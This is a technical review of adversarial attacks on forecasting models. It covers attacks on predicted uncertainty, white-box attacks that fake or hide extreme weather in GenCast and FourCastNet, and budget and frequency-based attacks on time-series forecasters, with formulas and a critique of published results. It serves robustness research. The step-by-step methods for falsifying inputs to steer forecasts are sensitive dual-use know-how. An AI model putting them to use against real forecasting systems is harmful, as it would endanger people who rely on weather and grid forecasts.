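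Comparing only the point forecast with later sales would not reveal the attack. Checking the intervals should reveal it after a few dozen forecasts, because with the spread halved, about 41 per cent of outcomes would fall outside the model's 90 per cent interval instead of 10 per cent.

*Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting* already lets an attacker target a list of statistics, so its method can attack the spread of a forecast without modification. To double the spread while keeping the mean fixed, an attacker could use the statistics y and (y − μ)² with targets μ and 4σ², where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the original forecast. Both statistics are smooth, so reparameterisation works.

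That paper also offers a measure of robustness that covers such attacks. The measure is the 1-Wasserstein distance between the forecasts before and after a perturbation, which is the average gap between their quantiles. Doubling the shop's standard deviation from 10 to 20 leaves the mean unchanged but gives a distance of about 8. A small distance guarantees that any statistic that changes gradually with y has moved little. The guarantee does not cover the chance of crossing a threshold, which can jump after a tiny shift. However, the paper reports only point-forecast errors from its experiments, so they do not show how easily an attacker can change DeepAR's spread.

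### What has been tried against predicted uncertainty

Attacks on uncertainty estimates began with image classifiers. *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (2021) describes an attack that makes a classifier less confident when it is right and more confident when it is wrong, without changing any predicted label. Very small perturbations are enough because they don't have to move an image across a class boundary. *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) describes an attacker who manipulates the uncertainty estimate, whether or not the prediction is correct, to make the model less useful to the software or operator that relies on its output.

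No attack published in 2025 or 2026 appears to target the interval width or quantiles of a time series forecaster. Zhang and colleagues define both their targeted and untargeted attacks by point errors. *Forecasting Fails* (2025), which covers weather models, lists spreading out the uncertainty in a hurricane's path as one of its attack objectives. Other researchers have attacked diffusion-based weather models, which also sample their forecasts.

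The closest work is on regression outside time series. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, let the attacker specify an entire target distribution and minimise its Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of mismatch, from the model's forecast. In one white-box test on synthetic data, the target had the same mean as the original forecast and four times the variance. The model was a Bayesian linear regression, whose predictive variance is

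σ² + xᵀΛ⁻¹x.

The first term is noise in the outcome, which no change to the input can affect. The second reflects uncertainty about the coefficients and grows as x moves away from the training data. With many training examples the second term is tiny, and Arce and colleagues expect such attacks to fail, so they trained the model on only ten. The attack pushed most inputs away from the data, as expected from the formula, but even a perturbation of a full standard deviation did not reach the target. If the two terms were 1 and 0.1, quadrupling their sum would require the second to grow 34-fold and x to become almost six times as large.

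Their other regression attacks came closer to the target but also changed the mean. In one, a winery reports slightly false measurements to a rating agency that uses a small Bayesian neural network. The attack aimed for twice the mean and four times the variance. At an L2 budget of 0.7, it raised the predicted chance of a quality score above 7.5 from almost zero to over 90 per cent, though the change in the mean alone could account for most of that rise. The researchers also attacked uncertainty by itself, on handwritten digits. A budget of 0.5 made predictions for familiar images about as uncertain as those for unfamiliar ones, and raising the uncertainty was easier than lowering it.

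DeepAR may be more exposed than the linear regression because its network computes σ from the input, so an attacker can also change the predicted noise. Models that output quantiles directly, such as the one in *Bayesian Transformer for Probabilistic Load Forecasting in Smart Grids* (2026), would be even easier to attack. The width of an interval is the difference between two outputs, so ordinary backpropagation gives its gradient without sampling. No published attack on forecasts has tested either point.

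An attacker cannot change the width of some prediction intervals. *ConfGuard* (2026) describes split conformal prediction for models that predict when a machine will fail. The method uses the model's errors on a separate set of data to set a margin, q, and gives every forecast f(x) the interval f(x) ± q. A perturbation can therefore only move the interval. However, the interval is no longer guaranteed to contain the true value with a given probability under attack, because that guarantee assumes that new inputs resemble those used to set q.

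Interval width can also help an attacker choose which time steps to alter. *INTARG* (Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues, 2026) tests an untargeted white-box attack on forecasts of household electricity use. The attack altered fewer than 10 per cent of time steps and raised the error by a factor of up to 2.42. The paper describes these as the steps where the model is most confident, but its rule selects those with the widest intervals, where a model is normally least confident. It also computes the error only on the attacked steps, which may be harder to forecast even without an attack. The result is better evidence that timing matters than that confident forecasts are the most vulnerable.

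## Attacks on global weather models

The German wind power model takes its maps from a weather forecast, so an attacker could instead steer the weather model that produces them. A false forecast could also do harm directly, by triggering a needless evacuation or hiding a storm. Three studies from 2025 use white-box access to attack weather models trained on past data. They assume that the attacker can alter the model's input, for instance by controlling a satellite, but do not test this assumption.

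### From scattered readings to a global forecast

A global weather model starts from a grid of temperature, wind, pressure and humidity values covering the Earth. Weather stations, balloons, ships, aircraft and satellites take readings at irregular locations, so a procedure called data assimilation merges the readings into one gridded state, the analysis. *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck, 2025) describes this procedure as a search for the state that best balances two errors. The observation error is the mismatch with the new readings, and the background error is the mismatch with a short-range forecast made from the previous analysis.

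For a single temperature and a single reading, the balance is a weighted average:

analysis = forecast + K · (reading − forecast), with K = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_o²),

where σ_b and σ_o are the typical errors of the forecast and the reading. Suppose the forecast is 10 °C with a typical error of 1 degree, and a station reports 13 °C with a typical error of 2 degrees. Then K is 0.2 and the analysis is 10.6 °C. An attacker who falsifies the reading by 1 degree moves the analysis by only 0.2 degrees. Real systems solve the same problem for millions of values at once, and each reading affects many cells around it.

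All three attacks skip this step and alter the grid directly. A real attacker would still have to find false readings that produce the altered grid. Imgrund and colleagues expect this to become easier, because developers are building models that forecast directly from observations, and an attacker could compute gradients through such a model back to each reading.

Learned weather models train on decades of past analyses. In *AIFS ENS becomes operational*, Lang and Magnusson explain that these models learn to predict the next analysis from the current one, then forecast by rollout, feeding each prediction back in as input.

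Two major weather centres now use learned models in daily operation. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) introduced a single-forecast version of its model, AIFS, in February 2025. In July it added an ensemble version, which it runs alongside its physics-based system (ECMWF, 2025). The second version of the ensemble has been in use since 12 May 2026. According to ECMWF's *aifs ens 2.0* model card, this version produces 51 forecasts four times a day, each covering 15 days.

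NOAA, the US national weather agency, has deployed a learned single-forecast model, a learned ensemble, and a hybrid that combines the learned ensemble with a physics-based one. The hybrid outperformed both ensembles in early tests, according to insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025). Wang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *The AIGFS, AIGEFS, and Hybrid GEFS (HGEFS) Applications*, describe the single-forecast model as an emulator of NOAA's physics-based system, made by fine-tuning a Google DeepMind model.

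Two of the three attacks target FourCastNet and the third targets GenCast, so none targets these operational systems. ECMWF stopped all real-time runs of externally developed learned models when it upgraded AIFS in May (ECMWF, 2026). White-box access to AIFS is still a realistic assumption, because ECMWF lets anyone download and run the model.

### GenCast and its forty denoising steps

GenCast, a diffusion model developed by Google, forecasts the weather in steps of 12 hours. For each step, it starts from random noise and removes it in 40 denoising steps, guided by the two most recent states of the atmosphere. Different starting noise gives different forecasts, which together form an ensemble.

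A two-day forecast consists of four 12-hour steps, which together take 160 passes through a large network. Backpropagation would need the intermediate results of every pass, which makes the exact gradient impractical to compute. Earlier attacks on diffusion models avoid this by picking one noise level at random and removing all the noise from there in a single pass. Imgrund and colleagues found this unreliable for weather. At a low noise level, the denoising pass changes the forecast only slightly, and at a high one the result depends heavily on the random draw.

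Their approximation divides the range of noise levels into n equal parts and draws one level from each. The model starts from noise at the highest of these levels, denoises to each lower level in turn, and ends at zero. With n = 2, the two-day forecast takes 8 passes instead of 160. The attack runs for 50 gradient steps and draws new noise each time, so the perturbation has to work across many draws.

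The attack is semi-targeted because the attacker chooses a region and a quantity to change. To fake a storm over London, for example, the attacker maximizes the lowest wind speed in an area around the city.

After every gradient step, the attack returns the perturbation of each variable to the allowed set:

δ ← (δ − mean(δ)) · min(ε, sd(δ)) / sd(δ),

where the mean and the standard deviation (sd) run over all cells of the globe. Subtracting the mean prevents the attack from, say, warming the whole planet. The second factor shrinks the perturbation if its standard deviation exceeds ε. Unlike clipping, this rule does not limit any single cell. On the grid of 65,160 cells, an attacker who put the whole budget into one cell could change it by about 255ε.

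### What the percentages mean

Imgrund and colleagues give their budgets as percentages, with a maximum of 0.25 per cent. These percentages measure the added noise relative to the standard deviation of the background error, and the attack may alter every cell. They write in the abstract that the attack changes less than 0.1 per cent of the measurements, which could be misread as the share of readings altered.

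The wording leaves open whether 0.25 per cent is the size of the perturbation itself or the increase it causes in the total noise. Independent errors add in squares, so raising the total by 0.25 per cent takes a perturbation of

√(1.0025² − 1) ≈ 0.07,

or 7 per cent of the background error's standard deviation. Ueyama, Kawamoto and Kera (2026), in *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions*, reran the attack and give the budget in the original code as 0.07 in normalised units, which fits the second reading. If that is right, the perturbations are almost 30 times as large as the percentages suggest, though still well below the normal uncertainty of the analysis. The rule would also let a single cell change by up to 18 standard deviations of the background error, which a weather service would probably notice.

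The maximum comes from a rough estimate of how much noise one satellite could introduce. About 100 satellites feed ECMWF's assimilation, so an average one accounts for about 1 per cent of the observation error, and Imgrund and colleagues chose a lower figure to be cautious. The estimate does not establish that one satellite's readings could produce the particular pattern of noise the attack requires, in every variable at once.

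### Fabricated and hidden extremes

The main test used 100 cities drawn at random from the 1,000 most populous urban centres, each with a random date in 2022. The attack altered the analysis from two days before that date and tried to produce extreme wind, heat or rain over the city. Weather counted as extreme if it departed from the seasonal norm by more than a threshold. Imgrund and colleagues calculated this threshold from yearly maxima and averaged it over the globe, so it was the same for every city. They measured the change in the median of five GenCast forecasts.

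| Quantity | Added noise needed for an extreme | Average shift at 0.25% |
|---|---|---|
| Wind speed | about 0.08% | 30.7 m/s |
| Temperature | about 0.08% | 24.6 °C |
| Rain in 12 hours | below 0.05% | 221 mm |

A wind of 30.7 metres per second is 111 kilometres per hour, close to hurricane force. Two existing attacks that use a single noise level never reached the thresholds for wind and rain within the budget, and only one of them reached the threshold for temperature. Cities far from the equator needed somewhat more noise. The researchers suspect this is because grid cells are closer together towards the poles, so altering an area of a given size there means changing more cells, which uses more of the budget.

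To find out which parts of the method matter, the researchers removed one part at a time in 200 of the tests. The table shows the remaining effect as a percentage of the full attack's effect.

| Version | Wind | Temperature | Rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without momentum and shrinking steps | 89.3 | 93.1 | 54.4 |
| Without the multi-level approximation | 59.3 | 71.6 | 33.9 |
| Without either | 56.0 | 62.9 | 18.4 |

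The approximation contributes more than the improved gradient steps for all three quantities. Rain depends strongly on both.

Imgrund and colleagues also tried to hide three real events, using the full budget two and a half days before each event's peak. For Cyclone Amphan, which flooded parts of South Asia in 2020, the altered forecast had no rain in the target area, and the storm weakened over the ocean instead. For the European heat wave of 2006, they lowered the temperature only in the eastern part, but the heat disappeared from neighbouring areas as well. The forecast temperature around the North Sea fell to between 5 and 10 °C, which is implausible for a heat wave. An attacker could avoid this by setting a target temperature instead of minimising the temperature.

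The third case was Hurricane Katrina in 2005. The attack lowered the forecast wind speed at the true landfall site near New Orleans and raised it at another location, and the forecast track moved away from the city. Imgrund and colleagues tracked the storm by its lowest air pressure, which was not part of the attack's objective. The model therefore moved the whole storm, not only its winds.

Each case is a single, hand-picked event. Weather services also issue new forecasts several times a day, so a real attacker would have to keep falsifying data until people had acted on the false forecast.

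### Masks on FourCastNet

*Forecasting Fails* presents WAAPO, a fully targeted attack in which the attacker specifies an entire weather map as the target. The attack was tested on FourCastNet, an Nvidia model that forecasts 20 variables in 6-hour steps on a grid of 721 by 1,440 cells. The goal in the experiment was to make the 24-hour forecast resemble the weather five days after the start.

With no limit on the perturbation, the attack brought the temperature forecast closer to this target than to the true temperatures. An unlimited attacker could simply feed the model a different day's weather, however, so this result says little about robustness. WAAPO therefore adds two masks. One restricts the perturbation to chosen variables, here the temperature two metres above the ground, and the other to a chosen region. The attack then minimises

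‖f(x + δ) − y_adv‖² + range penalty + roughness penalty.

The range penalty applies when forecast values exceed the variable's maximum over five days. The roughness penalty applies when the differences between neighbouring cells add up to more than usual. Both act on the weather fields, and neither limits δ directly, so WAAPO has no perturbation budget in the sense used so far.

Altering temperature alone across the globe worked almost as well as altering all 20 variables. In the regional test, the mask covered 200 by 300 cells over South America, or 50 by 75 degrees. The roughness penalty blended in the edges of the altered patch, which was plainly visible without it. The attack changed the forecast inside the region, but *Forecasting Fails* reports that the result did not resemble the target, and suggests that the model dilutes a local change by mixing in information from neighbouring areas.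 The paper supports all these results with only a handful of maps.

### Is the perturbation smaller than random noise?

*Forecasting Fails* also claims that its perturbations are smaller than random noise that barely affects FourCastNet. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.3 in every cell of every variable. The paper reports that the L2 norm of the perturbation is 0.565 times that of the noise for the global temperature attack and 0.105 times for the regional one.

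These ratios spread the perturbation over values it never touched. The noise alters all 20 variables everywhere, while WAAPO alters one variable, and in the regional test only 6 per cent of its cells. Dividing each ratio by the square root of the share of altered values gives the typical change where the attack acted:

| Attack | Reported ratio | Share of values altered | Typical change ÷ noise |
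|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature, whole globe | 0.565 | 1 in 20 | 2.5 |
| Temperature, South America | 0.105 | 1 in 346 | 2.0 |

Where the attack acts, its changes are two to two and a half times as large as the noise, or about 0.76 standard deviations globally and 0.59 in South America. In the global temperature data that Deng and colleagues use, one standard deviation is about 21 °C. If WAAPO standardises its data in the same way, it typically changed the temperature by about 16 °C across the globe and 12 °C in South America, which any forecaster would spot. The calculation assumes that the regional attack altered only temperature, as the text describes.

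The comparison shows again that direction matters more than total size, but it does not support the description of these perturbations as imperceptible.

### Changing the forecast in one place

Deng and colleagues designed their attack, FABLE, to change the forecast for one place and leave the rest the same, which makes a false heat wave over one city, for example, less conspicuous. To create the target forecast, the attacker takes the model's original forecast and raises or lowers the value at a chosen place and time step, by 9 to 10 degrees for temperature. The shift fades out over the neighbouring time steps and, in the global data, over the eight surrounding cells. The rest of the target is identical to the original forecast.

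The attacks are fully targeted, but the models are much smaller than operational ones. One covers North America with 1,320 grid points. The other is a version of FourCastNet that Deng and colleagues retrained to forecast a single variable on a coarse global grid of 2,048 cells. This version predicts all 12 steps of its three-day horizon in one pass, so these experiments do not test rollout.

FABLE does not perturb the input values directly. It first applies a Haar wavelet transform, which replaces each pair of neighbouring values by a scaled sum and a scaled difference:

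(x₁ + x₂)/√2 and (x₁ − x₂)/√2.

The transform turns the pair (10, 12) into the coefficients (15.6, −1.4). Changing the second coefficient raises one value and lowers the other by the same amount, so their average does not change. FABLE applies the transform along time, latitude and longitude in turn. Each 2×2×2 block of values then gives eight coefficients, one for the block's average and seven for differences within it.

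The attack uses Adam to minimise the distance to the target plus a penalty on changes to the coefficients. The penalty weight is 0.8 for differences along one dimension, 0.5 for differences along two and 0.2 for differences along all three, so fine, chequered patterns receive the smallest penalty. Deng and colleagues chose these weights because fine patterns disturb the natural correlation between neighbouring places and times less than broad ones do. They say they leave the block average unperturbed, although their printed algorithm updates it with the other coefficients.

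The formal budget allows perturbations of up to ε = 2.5 standard deviations, about 53 °C for the global temperature data. This limit hardly constrains the attack. The perturbations stay small mainly because of the penalty and the way Adam chooses its steps. FABLE changed the global temperature inputs by an average of 0.0087 standard deviations, or about 0.2 °C.

The table compares FABLE with two other attacks, PGD and one that uses Adam without wavelets. Errors inside and outside the target region are sums over all forecast values, in standard deviations. The last column gives the average change to an input value.

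| Forecast | Attack | Error inside | Error outside | Input change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America, temperature | FABLE | 0.37 | 1.3 | 0.014 |
| | Adam | 0.36 | 2.4 | 0.015 |
| | PGD | 0.41 | 9.7 | 0.035 |
| North America, rain | FABLE | 69.4 | 60.9 | 0.045 |
| | Adam | 63.0 | 146.8 | 0.126 |
| | PGD | 63.0 | 144.0 | 0.267 |
| Global (ERA5), temperature | FABLE | 3.05 | 21.6 | 0.009 |
| | Adam | 0.63 | 14.5 | 0.021 |
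| | PGD | 0.69 | 36.6 | 0.021 |
| Global (ERA5), solar radiation | FABLE | 3.87 | 34.1 | 0.002 |
| | Adam | 1.52 | 40.4 | 0.005 |
| | PGD | 1.62 | 84.5 | 0.013 |

FABLE always changes the input least but never comes closest to the target. In Deng and colleagues' results for global temperature, the plain Adam attack causes smaller errors than FABLE both inside the target region (0.63 against 3.05) and outside it (14.5 against 21.6). This contradicts their claim that FABLE consistently causes smaller errors outside the region than the other attacks.

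Both attacks succeeded for most purposes, and these differences look more serious than they are because the errors are summed. The inside region covers nine cells over 12 steps, or 108 values, so FABLE missed its temperature target by about 0.6 °C on average and the Adam attack by about 0.1 °C. Outside the region, both changed the forecast by about 0.02 °C or less.

FABLE did no better on rain than random noise. Its error inside the region was 69.4, compared with 69.0 when Deng and colleagues added random noise and kept the best of several tries. The Adam and PGD attacks only reduced the error to 63.0, so all of these methods had difficulty producing heavy rain at a chosen point. Rain was the easiest quantity to push to an extreme in the GenCast attack, but that attack only had to exceed a threshold, while FABLE had to match a value.

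The penalty's strength matters more than the choice of wavelet. On North American temperatures, a penalty 100 times stronger cut the average input change from 0.0135 to 0.0006 standard deviations, while the error inside the region rose only from 0.39 to 0.57. An attacker who accepts a slightly worse match can therefore use a far smaller perturbation.

### Is a steered forecast a model error?

Small changes to the atmosphere can grow into large ones, so a weather model is not necessarily defective when a tiny change to its input moves a temperature forecast by 25 degrees. In 2002 the meteorologist Ross Hoffman proposed using this property to control the weather. As Ueyama and colleagues summarise the idea, small, carefully designed disturbances could steer the atmosphere towards a desired outcome. Later studies have used physics-based models to compute such disturbances for typhoons and heavy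 rain. Finding them is mathematically the same problem that an attacker faces.

The sensitivity that lets an attack steer a forecast can therefore be genuine or spurious. If it is genuine, the real atmosphere would also have turned Katrina away had it started from the altered state. The model has then computed correctly from false data, and a better model would be just as vulnerable. If it is spurious, the model responds to a pattern that would not affect the real atmosphere. The forecast is wrong in both cases, but only a spurious response would be likely to make it disagree with a physics-based model run on the same data.

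Meteorologists have long measured the sensitivity of physics-based models with an adjoint, a program that computes the gradient of a forecast with respect to the initial state, as backpropagation does for a neural network. The two kinds of gradient sometimes agree. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) describes a comparison that used forecasts of the cyclone Xynthia's kinetic energy over the Bay of Biscay. The main driver of the storm's growth was the same narrow filament of moist air in both the adjoint and the learned model, so an attacker who altered that filament would be exploiting real physics.

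Agreement on one storm may not hold in general. *Sensitivity Fidelity Reveals Physical Dependencies Beyond Forecast Accuracy in Deep-Learning Earth-System Models* (Chen, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled comparison of four networks trained on the same simulations of a fluid heated from below. All four forecast the flow well, with relative errors below about 0.12 over 100 steps. The researchers then compared each network's gradients with those from the simulation's adjoint.

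Their results allow an estimate of how much of an attack would be genuine. Write g for the true gradient of the forecast quantity, ĝ for the network's gradient and θ for the angle between them. Under a small L2 budget ε, the attacker's best perturbation points along ĝ. It moves the network's forecast by ε‖ĝ‖ and the real fluid by ε‖g‖ cos θ, so the genuine share of the shift is

(‖g‖ / ‖ĝ‖) · cos θ.

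Chen and colleagues report cos θ and the relative error ‖ĝ − g‖ / ‖g‖, which give the ratio of the two lengths. The shares are rough because they are calculated from averages over 20 test runs.

| Network | Relative error of gradient | cos θ | Genuine share |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFactFormer-RB | 0.6 | 0.8 | nearly all |
| AFNO | 1.4 | 0.5 | about a third |
| FNO | about 2 | 0.3 | about a seventh |
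| Swin Transformer | about 2 | 0.3 | about a seventh |

Three of the four networks had gradients with a relative error above 1, which is worse than a gradient of zero everywhere. The Swin Transformer was the second most accurate forecaster, but its gradients were no better than those of the least accurate one. Forecast skill is therefore a poor guide to whether an attack exploits physics or a defect. FourCastNet is built on AFNO, but the networks here were trained on 50 runs of an idealised fluid rather than decades of atmospheric data, so the shares may not apply to it.

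The model's sensitivity in one of Deng and colleagues' experiments has to be spurious. The experiment targeted solar radiation, which in the ERA5 data is the sunlight that reaches the top of the atmosphere. It depends only on place, date and hour, so no disturbance of the atmosphere can change it. The attack nevertheless shifted the forecast at chosen places by 3.1 to 3.9 million joules per square metre, around 30 times the model's usual error, and the Adam version missed its target by only about 0.1 million on average. FABLE's temperature attack is also suspect if it really leaves the average of every block unchanged, since a fine chequered pattern in temperature alone is unlikely to cause a 10-degree change days later.

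Learned models can also react to input differences that nobody designed. When ECMWF started the first version of its AIFS ensemble from analyses made by its new physics-based system, the forecasts got worse, so ECMWF had to retrain the model and upgrade both systems on the same day. A learned model evidently adapts to how its initial states are made as well as to the weather they describe.

The GenCast attack is harder to judge. Ueyama and colleagues wanted to find disturbances that could in principle reduce real rainfall. Their method steers GenCast's denoising steps towards less rain and uses the resulting change in the atmosphere as the perturbation. They compared it with a version of the GenCast attack that altered only temperature and wind, 12 hours before the rain. On 219 extreme rain events from 2022, the attack removed 95 per cent of the forecast rain in the target area, while their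 method removed 31 to 85 per cent, depending on its strength.

Several signs suggest that the attack partly exploits defects in the model:

- Its perturbations were largest high in the atmosphere, although heavy rain of this kind forms mainly in the lower and middle layers.
- In some cases the rain vanished from the forecast without any increase nearby, whereas the guided method shifted some of it to neighbouring areas.
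- GenCast's internal representation of the weather drifted far from its normal course in the later denoising steps.
- When the researchers fed the perturbations to GraphCast, another learned model, rain decreased in examples from India and Brazil but not enough in one from Japan.

None of these signs is decisive. Water that does not fall as rain can stay in the air as vapour for a while, and the third sign uses GenCast to check GenCast's own output. Success on GraphCast could mean that the sensitivity is genuine, or that two models trained on similar data share a defect. Failure in Japan is also ambiguous, because learned models differ on typhoon rain even without an attack. Amphan faded from the forecast smoothly and believably, but this is not evidence either, because a diffusion model learns to produce realistic weather whatever its input.

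A direct test would run a physics-based model from both the original analysis and the altered one, and measure how far the targeted quantity moves. Dividing that shift by the shift in the learned model gives the share of the learned model's sensitivity that is genuine. Ueyama and colleagues leave this test to future work and warn that it is not simple. Physics-based models need an initial state in which wind, temperature and pressure are consistent with each other, and a perturbation that upsets this balance may die out within hours. If the model's physics damps the perturbation, the real atmosphere would probably damp it too, and the sensitivity is spurious. But if the software that prepares the initial state filters out the perturbation first, the test is inconclusive.

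Two physics-based models also differ from each other, so the share needs a baseline, such as the shift in a second physics-based model. Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by training the network on output from the same simulation it is later compared with, so the two can disagree only because the network learned imperfectly. They ran a set of fixed perturbations through both, and the networks with the worst gradients also responded least like the simulated fluid. Repeating this with perturbations optimised for an attack, and with simulated weather instead of a heated fluid, would measure the genuine share directly.

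## What time-series data allow the attacker to change

The norms that limit a perturbation come from work on images, where one altered pixel among tens of thousands is hard to see. A series has far fewer values and people usually view it as a line, so one altered point can stand out as a spike. Wang, Du and colleagues (2024), in *TSFool*, illustrate this with inputs to two classifiers, changing one pixel of a photograph and one point of a recorded heartbeat by 37.72 per cent each. The altered pixel is hard to find, but the spike in the heartbeat is obvious.

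A norm also doesn't measure whether a change fits the values around it. Suppose an attacker has 96 hourly temperatures. Raising one by 1 degree makes a spike, while raising all 96 by 1 degree leaves the shape of the line unchanged. Both changes have an L∞ norm of 1. The spike also has an L2 norm of 1, but the even shift has an L2 norm of √96 ≈ 9.8, so the less conspicuous change counts as almost ten times larger.

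The untargeted attack in *TSFool* therefore also compares the altered series' distance from typical members of its true class with its distance from typical members of the class the model now assigns. Forecasting has no classes, so researchers have had to adapt the perturbation budget in other ways.

### Budgets that follow the series

A fixed ε allows a larger change, relative to normal variation, in a calm series than in a volatile one. A change of 0.5 °C is 2.5 standard deviations for a cellar whose temperature has a standard deviation of 0.2 °C, but only 0.1 standard deviations for outdoor air with a standard deviation of 5 °C. Standardising each variable over the training data removes this difference between series, but not between calm and volatile periods of the same series, such as a share price.

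To adjust for this, Zhang and colleagues scale ε by the variance of each input window, but this makes the real size of the allowed change depend on the unit of measurement. With ε = 0.25 and a standard deviation of 2 megawatts, the attacker may change each reading by 1 megawatt. In kilowatts, the same window has a variance of 4,000,000, and the limit becomes 1,000,000 kilowatts, or 500 standard deviations. Scaling by the standard deviation allows 0.5 megawatts in either unit. Scaling by the variance is harmless only if the data are already standardised.

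*Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* instead lets each reading change by up to 10 per cent of its own value. This rule suits solar power, for example, because night readings of zero must stay at zero. But the permitted change depends on where the scale has its zero. A temperature of 10 °C may change by 1 degree, while the same temperature written as 283 kelvin may change by 28.

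Zhang and colleagues also limit how many readings the attacker may alter. With a look-back window of L steps, the perturbation has to satisfy

‖δ‖₀ ≤ rL and ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε,

where r is the share of steps open to change. Most of their tests use L = 128, so r = 0.25 allows 32 altered readings. There are about 10³⁰ ways to choose 32 steps out of 128, so they do not search for the best set and simply alter the most recent steps. To support this choice, they computed the gradient for every input step and recorded the 25 steps with the largest values. Steps close to the forecast appeared most often. One model, Moirai, instead reacted most at certain fixed positions, perhaps because it reads the series in blocks.

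If an attacker can change only k readings, a single output of a linear forecaster can move by at most ε times the sum of the k largest weights. With the weights (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) from the earlier example, changing only the reading with weight 0.6 achieves 60 per cent of the full shift. Controlling a whole curve is harder. Many of the tests have a horizon of 48 steps, and changing 32 readings cannot in general satisfy a separate condition at each step, however large ε is.

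In the targeted tests, larger budgets brought the forecast closer to the target up to a point, after which the match sometimes got worse. Zhang and colleagues mention oversteering, which fits the tendency of sign steps to overshoot. The constraint cannot explain the decline, because a larger budget still permits every smaller perturbation.

### Adding frequencies to the loss

A different way to avoid conspicuous spikes is to penalise them in the attacker's loss. Fre-CW, the white-box targeted attack by Feng and colleagues, does this with the discrete Fourier transform, which describes a series of T values as a sum of waves:

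F_k = Σ y_t · e^(−2πikt/T), summed over t = 0, …, T − 1.

The size of F_k shows how strongly the series contains a wave that completes k cycles over the T values. The attack adds a frequency term to the adapted Carlini–Wagner loss and minimises

L = (1 − w) · L_time + w · L_freq, with

- L_time = ‖δ‖₂ + MSE(f(x + δ), y_adv)
- L_freq = |F(x + δ) − F(x)| + |F(f(x + δ)) − F(y_adv)|

Each line has one part that keeps the input close to the original and one that pulls the forecast towards the target. (One printed formula compares the forecast's spectrum with that of the model's original forecast, which would pull the forecast back to where it started. The algorithm uses the target.)

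The frequency term uses absolute differences. The table shows three perturbations of four readings, each with an L2 size of 0.2.

| Perturbation | Fourier coefficients | Sum of sizes | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | (0.4, 0, 0, 0) | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1) | (0, 0, 0.4, 0) | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| (0.2, 0, 0, 0) | (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2) | 0.8 | 0.16 |

A single spike contains every frequency, so the frequency term penalises it twice as much as a regular pattern of the same size. With 96 readings, it would penalise the spike almost ten times as much as the pattern. With squared differences, all three changes would receive the same penalty, and the frequency term would only repeat what the time term already measures. Feng and colleagues give a different reason for using absolute differences, which is that the few strongest frequencies would dominate a squared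 loss and make it unstable. They also normalise the spectra first, so the exact ratios differ in their attack. In the example they plot, the input altered by Fre-CW has fewer small spikes than the one altered without the frequency term.

The attack was tested on PatchTST and DLinear, both forecasting 96 steps ahead. The data were four sets of electricity transformer readings, one set of weather readings and the electricity use of 321 customers. The table gives the mean absolute distance between the forecast and the target, with and without the frequency term.

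| Data | PatchTST, time only | PatchTST, Fre-CW | DLinear, time only | DLinear, Fre-CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer 1, hourly | 0.349 | 0.340 | 0.331 | 0.316 |
| Transformer 2, hourly | 0.263 | 0.250 | 0.259 | 0.244 |
| Transformer 1, 15 minutes | 0.210 | 0.198 | 0.239 | 0.228 |
| Transformer 2, 15 minutes | 0.185 | 0.169 | 0.163 | 0.154 |
| Weather | 0.093 | 0.086 | 0.121 | 0.120 |
| Electricity use | 0.164 | 0.154 | 0.159 | 0.151 |

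Fre-CW came 1 to 9 per cent closer to the target than the time-only attack in every comparison. Part of this small gain may come from tuning, since Feng and colleagues chose w from four values and the time-only attack has no such setting. On the first hourly dataset, Fre-CW worked best with w between 0.5 and 0.7, and its advantage was largest at medium budgets. In an untargeted test on PatchTST, Fre-CW caused more error than PGD on one dataset (0.552 against 0.514) but less on the other (0.498 against 0.531).

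The Fourier transform treats readings as evenly spaced. In 96 hourly readings, a daily cycle repeats four times, so it appears in coefficient 4. If the sensor misses a few hours and the remaining readings are joined without gaps, the cycle no longer matches a single wave and spreads over several coefficients. Feng and colleagues suggest using a transform for unevenly spaced readings instead.

### The same hour in many windows

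Fre-CW and most other attacks compute a separate perturbation for each input window. But a forecaster that updates every hour reads each measurement many times, as the window moves forward. Suppose it predicts the next hour's electricity demand by extending the latest trend:

forecast = 1.5 · newest reading − 0.5 · previous reading.

An attacker who wants high forecasts can change each reading by 1 megawatt. Raising the newest reading and lowering the previous one increases any single forecast the most, by 2 megawatts.

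| Forecast made after | Change to hour 2 | Change to hour 3 | Change to hour 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hour 3 | −1 | +1 | – |
| Hour 4 | – | −1 | +1 |

Hour 3 would have to be 1 megawatt too high for the first forecast and 1 megawatt too low for the second. A database holds only one value for that hour, so an attacker who falsifies stored readings cannot do both. The attacker's best choice on average is to raise every reading by 1 megawatt. Each forecast then rises by 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 megawatt, half as much as before.

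The temporally unified attack of 2026 computes such a shared perturbation for a neural forecaster. It is untargeted and works on a whole test series at once:

1. Start with one perturbation value for every reading in the series, all set to zero.
2. Cut the altered series into overlapping windows, run the forecaster on each, and compute the gradient of its squared error.
3. For each reading, add up the gradients from every window that contains it.
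4. Rescale these totals and add them to those from earlier rounds, as momentum.
5. Move each reading by 1 per cent of its value in the direction of the total's sign, and clip the overall change at 10 per cent.
6. Repeat from step 2, for ten rounds in all.

In the two-reading example, hour 3 has a gradient of 1.5 as the newest reading and −0.5 as the previous one. The sum is positive, so the attack raises the hour 3 reading. With windows of 96 readings, most readings appear in 96 windows, and the attack sums the gradients from all of them. This adds little computation, because each window still needs only one backward pass per round.

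The white-box tests covered four forecasters with different designs and three datasets, with the window and horizon both set to 96 hours. The table shows the average rise in mean squared error when every reading had to keep one value.

| Data | Strongest of eight other attacks | Unified attack |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 6.4% | 10.9% |
| Electricity use | 8.4% | 25.7% |
| Traffic | 3.1% | 9.5% |

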